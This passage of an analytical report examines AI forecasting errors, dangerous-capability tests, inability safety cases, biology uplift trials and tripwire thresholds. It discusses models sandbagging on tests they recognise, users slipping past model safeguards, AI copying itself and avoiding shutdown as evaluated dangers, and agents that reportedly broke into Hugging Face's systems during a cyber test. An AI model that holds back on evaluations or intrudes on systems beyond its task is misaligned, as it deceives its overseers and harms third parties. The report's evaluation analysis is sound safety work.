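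By the experts' own figures, the relevant risk was five times their headline estimate. The break-even probability in the earlier example, about 0.33%, lies between the two, so precautions are worth taking only at the higher figure. The experts may have correctly judged how an ability affects the risk but still given a misleading total because they thought the ability was years away.

A later survey casts doubt on the 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts after the o3 result was known. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have heard of the result, or may have thought that a written test mattered less once a model had passed it. Conditional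 forecasts may be poor guides to what people think once the condition is met. The middle half of the answers also ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, so a developer's decision could depend on which respondent it believed.

Low estimates may also depend on safeguards being in place. In the 2025 study, the experts considered a world in which AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus from synthetic genetic material. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A developer that dropped its safeguards because the estimate was only 0.4% would bring back much of the risk.

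### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 330 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys meant to replace conflicting narratives with beliefs that others can check.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results suggest its median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

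A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set this small, luck can produce much of that gain. For example, a model with a 20% chance on each problem solves five or more about 16% of the time. The question also asked for the best score by any model, so each new model was another chance for a lucky high score. The forecast of 14% was still too low, but the 19-point gap is a poor measure of how far the experts had misjudged AI's general ability.

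In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a better measure, METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was still below the experts' forecast, but most of the growth they expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

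The experts seem to have assumed a slow trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December means one doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run rate for the 50% horizon. At METR's faster rate since 2024, the 80% horizon would have reached about 11 hours by the end of the year.

Their longer forecast assumed an even sharper slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that models would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, it would double less than once every two years. Growth could slow that much, but anyone who uses the experts' date to rule out eight-hour tasks before 2030 needs a reason to expect that slowdown.

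The wording of a question can make a forecast look more like a probability than it is. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would closely mirror a "rapid progress" scenario, which fits some claims by heads of AI companies. But a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, pointed out that respondents were asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A respondent who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would therefore answer 23%, even though they saw no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The commenter was not sure that this was an error. The institute running the panel agreed to correct a related omission, as it had not mentioned that the question asked only which scenario would best match reality.

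### Errors in the other direction

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

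Forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do laboratory work with AI. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people, who predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three main tasks in a trial of laboratory skills, but 5.2% did. The median virologist predicted 40%, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. After the respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

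On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. The event has not happened, so the earlier forecast has not been scored as a miss. But anyone who planned around it was preparing for a date that the same forecasters later thought was too early.

In both the tournament and the laboratory survey, superforecasters predicted less change than the experts did. This made them less accurate on AI tests but more accurate on questions about green technology and the novices. Their record may come partly from usually expecting little change, which is right on most questions. If so, they would be least reliable at judging whether a case will be an exception, which is the judgment that matters most for ruling out rapid gains.

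Superforecasters' expectations for AI may be moving closer to those of experts. A Forecasting Research Institute panel that included both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

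Forecasts have missed in both directions, which suggests that forecasters should not simply make every date earlier. The AI results that came earlier than forecast were test scores, while the changes that fell short of forecasts required equipment, factories or hands-on skill. Experts may therefore be dating software-only scenarios too late, but not necessarily those that need laboratory work. A handful of cases can't establish this, and newer models might help novices more than those of mid-2025 did.

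### Does a miss on benchmarks carry over to catastrophe?

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on any long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The data therefore do not support dismissing superforecasters' low estimates of disaster because they misjudged AI tests. But most of the questions were not about AI, so this is a weak test of whether accuracy about AI in particular is related to views on risk.

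A stronger test comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts suggested by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

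At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

Participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published code for the project, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk of AI doom at 3% and the chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030 at 15%. Her estimate would still be 3% after such an attack, so the question is not a crux for her. If an attack would instead raise her estimate to 10%, the absence of one would have to lower it to about 1.8%, because the two estimates,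 weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 3%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the two groups of participants was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that resolving it would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. The paper also notes that the questions were probably correlated, so adding up their separate effects would not show how far the groups would converge by 2030.

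Progress on tests mattered so little because both groups already expected very capable AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI would often develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain hard, and how well society would respond.

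Faster progress is relevant mainly to one of these disagreements, how soon AI will far surpass people. Suppose a sceptic's 0.12% combines a 12% chance that this happens by 2100 with a 1% chance that it then ends in catastrophe. If surprising test results lead the sceptic to raise the 12% to 60%, the total rises to 0.6%. That fivefold increase could change a decision about precautions, but 0.6% is still only about a thirtieth of the worried group's 20%. To close the rest of the gap, the sceptic would also have to raise the 1%, and scores in mathematics or programming are poor evidence of whether such AI would cause a catastrophe.

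The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. In a discussion of the results, one reader said that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue this way, since precedent is against them. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The second reader's point is weaker now, because those records came mostly from geopolitics and superforecasters have since done badly at predicting AI test results. It still has some force, because those tests did not measure the steps that the sceptics doubted.

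Wrong forecasts of benchmark results cast much more doubt on predictions of when AI will gain an ability than on predictions that an attacker would fail at a later step. If a company sets a scenario aside because experts expect the necessary skill after 2030, the errors in forecasting MATH scores, the Olympiad medal and the virology test are direct evidence against that decision. If the company is instead relying on the attacker failing later, it needs evidence about that later step.

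Forecasters will have more evidence in 2030, when the tournament's next large group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

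## Capability tests and human trials

A developer can test whether an existing model has a dangerous ability instead of relying on a forecast. If the model fails the test, the developer can make an inability argument, which says the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare this to trusting that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, whereas a control argument would rely on the robber being in jail.

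### The steps of the argument

The developer first lists threat scenarios. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers cyberattacks, and each of its scenarios names an attacker, a method and a target. In one, someone with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer doesn't have to test every scenario, because a model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. Nobody can list kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to take the model offline.

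If the list leaves out a scenario, evaluators can wrongly rule out a danger even when every test is accurate. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a company may not know about them. Testing only the easiest attacks also assumes that AI and people find the same things easy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt this because models learn differently from people. A language model that also learned from genetic data, for instance, might spot biological threats that people miss.

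Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. These are safe tasks that a model should be able to do if it could cause the harm, so failing them implies that it could not. Clymer and colleagues give these examples:

| Harm | Route to it | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists make a biological weapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions about developing such weapons |
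| AI systems gain destructive power by themselves | They earn money and copy themselves across the internet | Open an account on an online job marketplace |
| AI systems steal a more powerful model | They break into the developer's servers | Find flaws in a login system, given the relevant information |

Failing a proxy task is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could easily fail it too. Suppose evaluators start with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and harmless models fail the task 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would fail half the time, a failure lowers it only to about 6%.

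The task also needs a pass mark. Goemans and colleagues set it by the scores of people at different skill levels. In cybersecurity, the model should not enable a non-expert to perform as well as an apprentice. To set that mark, evaluators have to measure how well people do without the model, but volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. A developer that wants to release its model also has a motive to choose tasks the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking outsiders to check the choice.

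Evaluators then try to bring out the model's full ability and record whether it still fails. If they don't try hard enough, or the model holds back, a dangerous model can fail the test and seem harmless.

Finally, the developer has to argue that the model will remain incapable for as long as people use it. Users may make it more capable by building better software around it or training it further. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products depend on a model owned by another company, which may update it without notice. The product's owner may then have tested a different model from the one its customers are using. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing after release, forecast future gains, or show that the model is far from dangerous. Continued testing helps only if the developer can still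 withdraw the model, which it can't do once others have a copy.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a model fails a task in all of 30 independent attempts. Its true success rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 attempts, p is 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation, in this case 10%.

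| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% produces this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have a 97% chance of no successes in a 30-attempt test. But someone who made 1,000 independent attempts with it would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To exclude a success rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

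Such a low success rate matters more if an attacker can easily try again. If a computer can run the attack and check whether it worked, 1,000 attempts may take little effort. In a laboratory, one attempt can take weeks, and a beginner may not know why it failed. Thirty failures are therefore stronger evidence against a biological threat that requires laboratory work than against an automated cyberattack.

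The bound also covers only the tasks that evaluators tested. Suppose a model can always break into 5% of real computer systems and never into the rest. If evaluators test it on 30 systems chosen at random, there is a 21% chance that it will fail to break into any of them. Testing each of those systems a hundred times could produce 3,000 failures, but it would not reduce that chance.

Developers also have to decide how many attempts count as one test. Anthropic once planned to treat a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it thought a 10% success rate could probably be raised easily. A model with that rate would pass 65% of the time under this rule, compared with 10% with a single try. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability, the reported score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Zach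 Stein-Perlman cites both cases in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) to show how much the scoring rule matters.

### When the model could have done better

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to bring out a model's full ability, because more attempts don't help if evaluators use the model badly in every one.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test from Meta. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Stein-Perlman says the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but that Meta was wrong to rule them out based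 on its test.

A model's score can vary more between evaluators than between the model and its successor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic was worse at eliciting the model's capabilities, but acknowledges that there may have been a good reason for the difference.

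Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available check. Experts do the proxy task, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. If the model still can't do the task, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the methods the experts used. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because this training can reinforce a successful method only if the model tries one. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can still miss an ability if there are too few examples, the training goes wrong, or the model can succeed only by some other method.

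Goemans and colleagues base the amount of testing effort on the attacker's skill. A modest search for good prompts and tools may be enough to rule out that a model would help an amateur. For a skilled group, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, scaffolding and training until further work brings little gain. They should also follow public leaderboards to see what others achieve with similar models. Some attackers may still get better results than the evaluators. A government, for instance, could train a model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen.

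A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). To do this selectively, it would have to recognise that it was being tested. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. They expected fine-tuning to expose sandbagging, because a model could resist the training only if its abilities had jumped suddenly. Barnett and Thiergart reply that fine-tuning works only where people can provide examples of success, which they cannot do for a type of cyberattack that nobody has discovered.

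In a more recent post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is less confident than Goemans and colleagues were. It considers tests of whether models can act covertly weak because the models probably recognise the tests and could be holding back, and because evaluators may not bring out their full ability. According to the post, METR broadly agrees with AI companies that current assessments are reliable, but is less certain than they are. In the earlier proxy-task example, a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and fail on purpose would raise its overall chance of failing from 5% to 24%, and the chance that a model that failed was dangerous from 0.6% to about 3%.

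### Can a test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model that fails a task might succeed with a better prompt, scaffolding or training, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have found the best ones. A model that lacks part of a skill may even learn that part from material in the prompt.

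Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators need to know only what attackers could get the model to do, which may be less than everything it could do. If the evaluators are better than the attackers at using the model, their failure suggests that the attackers would fail too. Evaluators can have this advantage over amateurs because they can test a version without safeguards and train it for the task. They may not have it over a government, and they lose much of it if the model leaks or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart say that current tests do not meet this standard, though in principle tests could. They see a harder problem with models that act by themselves, because such a model might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

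The reply to their general claim is that a wide margin can make up for imperfect elicitation. Clymer and colleagues point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In principle, someone might always find a better way to use it, but the improvement would have to be enormous to make it dangerous. Evaluators can estimate the margin for a newer model by testing it on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it.

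The Naptime result gives a rough idea of how wide a margin may need to be. Going from 5% to 71% multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 47. If a model counts as dangerous once it succeeds half the time, it would have to score below about 2% to stay under that limit after a 47-fold improvement in its odds. A model that scores 30% would reach the limit if its odds improved only 2.3-fold. Naptime is an extreme case because the first attempt at elicitation was poor, so a careful evaluator might reasonably allow for a smaller gain.

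The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to write the cyber template, thinks confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the thresholds for stronger safeguards. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls the argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities. Near the thresholds, however, the tests may not represent the real danger, the threshold may be too high, or the model may be sandbagging. Developers then need to show that their safeguards would prevent misuse. They also still need to show that the model can't deliberately cause harm despite those safeguards, which is a narrower inability claim.

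So the dispute is largely about how much evaluators may assume. A model's failure on a test can help rule out a dangerous capability only if evaluators assume a limit on how much better someone else could do with the model. They can compare that assumption with the gains that others have obtained from earlier models after release.

### What company test reports leave out

A test supports a developer's claim that its model is safe only if some possible result would have led the developer to conclude otherwise.

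Stein-Perlman complains that AI companies mostly don't explain in their reports which results would change their conclusions. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported four biology tests. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI described as nearing saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats but had not reached that level. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI did not explain how it drew this line. Google DeepMind similarly cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing its biology scores with people's.

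*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the expert comparison missing from Google DeepMind's results, using expert scores from other studies. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. On one test, the comparison favoured the model because the experts had answered a harder version of the questions.

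The format of a test can also hide progress, making it seem that a capability has stopped improving. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer to each question. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

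Reed and colleagues checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published reporting standard. None of the three reports gave:

- an example question from any of the chemical and biological tests
- full details of how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities
- concrete results that would have overturned the conclusion

Reed and colleagues sent each company their assessment and invited objections before finalising it. They acknowledge that companies may have reasons for these gaps. Details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, and a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of applying a fixed rule. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for many individual tests. Reed and colleagues still want companies to announce in advance which combination of results would indicate a higher risk,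 even if they later revise it. If some details must stay secret, they suggest that the company let an independent reviewer see everything and publicly vouch for the work.

Readers also have difficulty judging that kind of review if they don't know who did it. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Access matters because an evaluator who could use only the public version, with its safeguards on, may have measured how often the model refuses rather than what it can do.

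A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high thresholds. The commenter argued that models are less useful in practice than their high test scores suggest, because the tests do not require them to keep track of long work or learn as they go. If that is right, a developer could reasonably clear a model that beats experts on these tests. Checking this requires trials in which people attempt the real work with and without AI.

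### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift studies measure how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it. The largest one in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

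The participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a safe stand-in virus. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

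| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better on the cell task, at 79.7% against 62.5%. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

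Because so few people finished the central tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical similar task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but is also compatible with AI making success somewhat less likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

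The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the central tasks. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The researchers had chosen the number of participants based on their expectation that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed.

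The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted success rates of 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group, a ratio of 2.25. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which makes a true rate above about 13% unlikely and is strong evidence that the 27% forecast was far too high. The trial doesn't clearly refute the uplift they expected, because the observed ratio was 0.79 with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. The trial is therefore better evidence that few beginners could do this work in eight weeks than that AI made no difference to them.

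### Why the result excludes little about later models

Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers notes that four new frontier models launched during the trial. Companies had released still newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026.

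To extend the result to those models, a developer would need to know why the participants failed. Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. The AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the correct ones. Better models could avoid these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention newer specialised biology models that make fewer errors in analysing sequences.

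Other obstacles, such as a lack of practical skill, could last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to complete the cell task. If practical skill was the main obstacle, a model with better knowledge would help less than its test scores suggest. But future users may be better at asking AI for help than the trial's participants, who had only four hours of training. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

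The trial also does not represent a complete threat scenario. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But an attacker could have previous training or spend more than eight weeks on the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

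The trial's findings still matter for decisions about the models it tested. They are direct evidence that a model can beat experts on a written test without turning novices into capable laboratory workers. The developer of a newer model can't claim the same 5.2% for that model but can use the internet group as a baseline. METR's account suggests that a future increase of 15 percentage points, for example, would now be easier to interpret.

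### Other uplift trials

AI has helped novices much more with work they can do on a computer. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

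The interval for computer work starts just above where the interval for laboratory work ends, which suggests that the kind of task matters. But Zhang measured accuracy while Hong and colleagues measured success at physical tasks, and the two studies had different participants and models. A developer could use the laboratory result to argue that planning help alone is not enough to make a novice dangerous, but not to rule out harm from a plan that a trained person would carry out.

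Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a smaller lab trial with ten employees who had no lab experience, split into two groups of five. The group with OpenAI's o1 did somewhat better at getting bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, but ten people are far too few to show whether the model helped. If the true success rates were 30% without AI and 60% with it, for example, the group without AI would still tie or win about 25% of the time.

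People with training may gain more from AI than novices do. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. With the model, the accuracy of written answers about biological threats rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists who planned catastrophic scenarios scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. Both studies measured written work, and trials of experts doing the laboratory work would be harder to organise. METR says researchers should start piloting such trials now, because novices are only one of the groups that matter.

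Time is a bigger obstacle to more trials than cost. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million for one leading set of written biology tests and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. But it took four people more than a year, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's account therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the written tests that companies give each new model. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards. It can add them later if it still controls access to the model, but not once people have downloaded their own copies.

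## Thresholds and tripwires set in advance

A developer that tests its models regularly only has to rule out a dangerous capability until the next test, not for years ahead. For this to be safe, it has to set a warning level below the dangerous level, test often enough that no model can pass from the warning level to the dangerous level unnoticed, and act once a model reaches the warning level. A tripwire is a measurable result, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action.

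### From if-then commitments to law

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes promises that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) includes a promise to delay deployment if needed. In the primer, he acknowledges that the best models of the time could not yet cause a catastrophe, but warns that progress could be fast and hard to predict. People who disagree about timing can accept the same commitment, because someone who thinks a capability is 20 years away loses little by promising safeguards for when it arrives.

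Anthropic had already built its first Responsible Scaling Policy on this principle in September 2023. The policy specified the safeguards for its early levels in detail and left those for later levels largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about what stronger models could do (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

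OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For self-improvement, OpenAI describes High as a warning level, because it wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety work it will need at Critical.

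A high score doesn't stop work automatically. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and can declare that a model has reached a level or ask for more research. Company leadership can reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI also tracks only dangers that meet five conditions. One is that evaluators can measure the capability, so a danger that nobody can measure has no tripwire.

California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out the EU AI Act's requirements for developers in more detail. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match the Code and California's law. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year earlier.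 Outside rules make it harder for a company to remove dangers from a list it wrote itself.

### How wide the margin has to be

The gap between the warning level and the dangerous level has to cover all the progress that could occur before the developer acts. If an ability grows exponentially, then:

growth between tests = 2^(days between tests ÷ doubling time in days)

METR has measured two growth rates for its time horizon, a doubling every 196 days and a doubling every 89 days. Between tests six months apart, the time horizon would grow 1.9-fold at the slower rate and 4.1-fold at the faster one. If a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the warning level can be no higher than 21 hours at the slower rate, or 9.7 hours at the faster one.

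The developer also needs time to build safeguards after the warning. If that takes three months and the tests are six months apart, the margin has to cover nine months.

| Test interval plus time to respond | Growth at one doubling per 196 days | Growth at one doubling per 89 days | Highest safe warning level at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 20 hours |
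| 6 months | 1.9-fold | 4.1-fold | 9.7 hours |
| 9 months | 2.6-fold | 8.4-fold | 4.7 hours |

A low warning level causes more false alarms. If a developer sets it at 4.7 hours and progress then slows to the 196-day rate, models will take about 20 months to reach 40 hours, and the developer will have paid for safeguards long before it needed them. Testing every month would allow a warning level of up to 32 hours if the developer could respond at once, but a level that high would not be useful because METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours.

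Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in the size of its models. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) records that its latest tests had been three days late and that it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. The company also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict how large its buffer was. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

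With a doubling time of 89 days, moving from three months to six raised the necessary margin from about twofold to fourfold. But a rushed test that underestimates a model's time horizon by half uses up as much of the margin as 89 days of progress. If the extra time corrects an error of that size, the two effects roughly cancel out. A developer could avoid the choice by running quick tests often and thorough ones less often, as OpenAI's framework provides.

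The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas a developer's models improve in steps. If each new model has three times the time horizon of the last, a twofold margin is too small, however often the developer tests the old model. The developer has to test each new model before giving it access to anything it could misuse, and possibly test unfinished versions during training.

### Models in use before release

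A test just before release comes too late for some threat scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The break-in did not depend on customers having access to the model. To rule out such a scenario, a developer has to test a model before its own staff use it widely or connect it to tools.

OpenAI's framework covers agents that the company uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The rule applies to misalignment and automated research. At the faster rate, a time horizon grows by about a quarter in 30 days. The 30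 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so staff may have been using the model for some time by then. The rule doesn't set a deadline for testing the model.

### What the cyber threshold did for Astra

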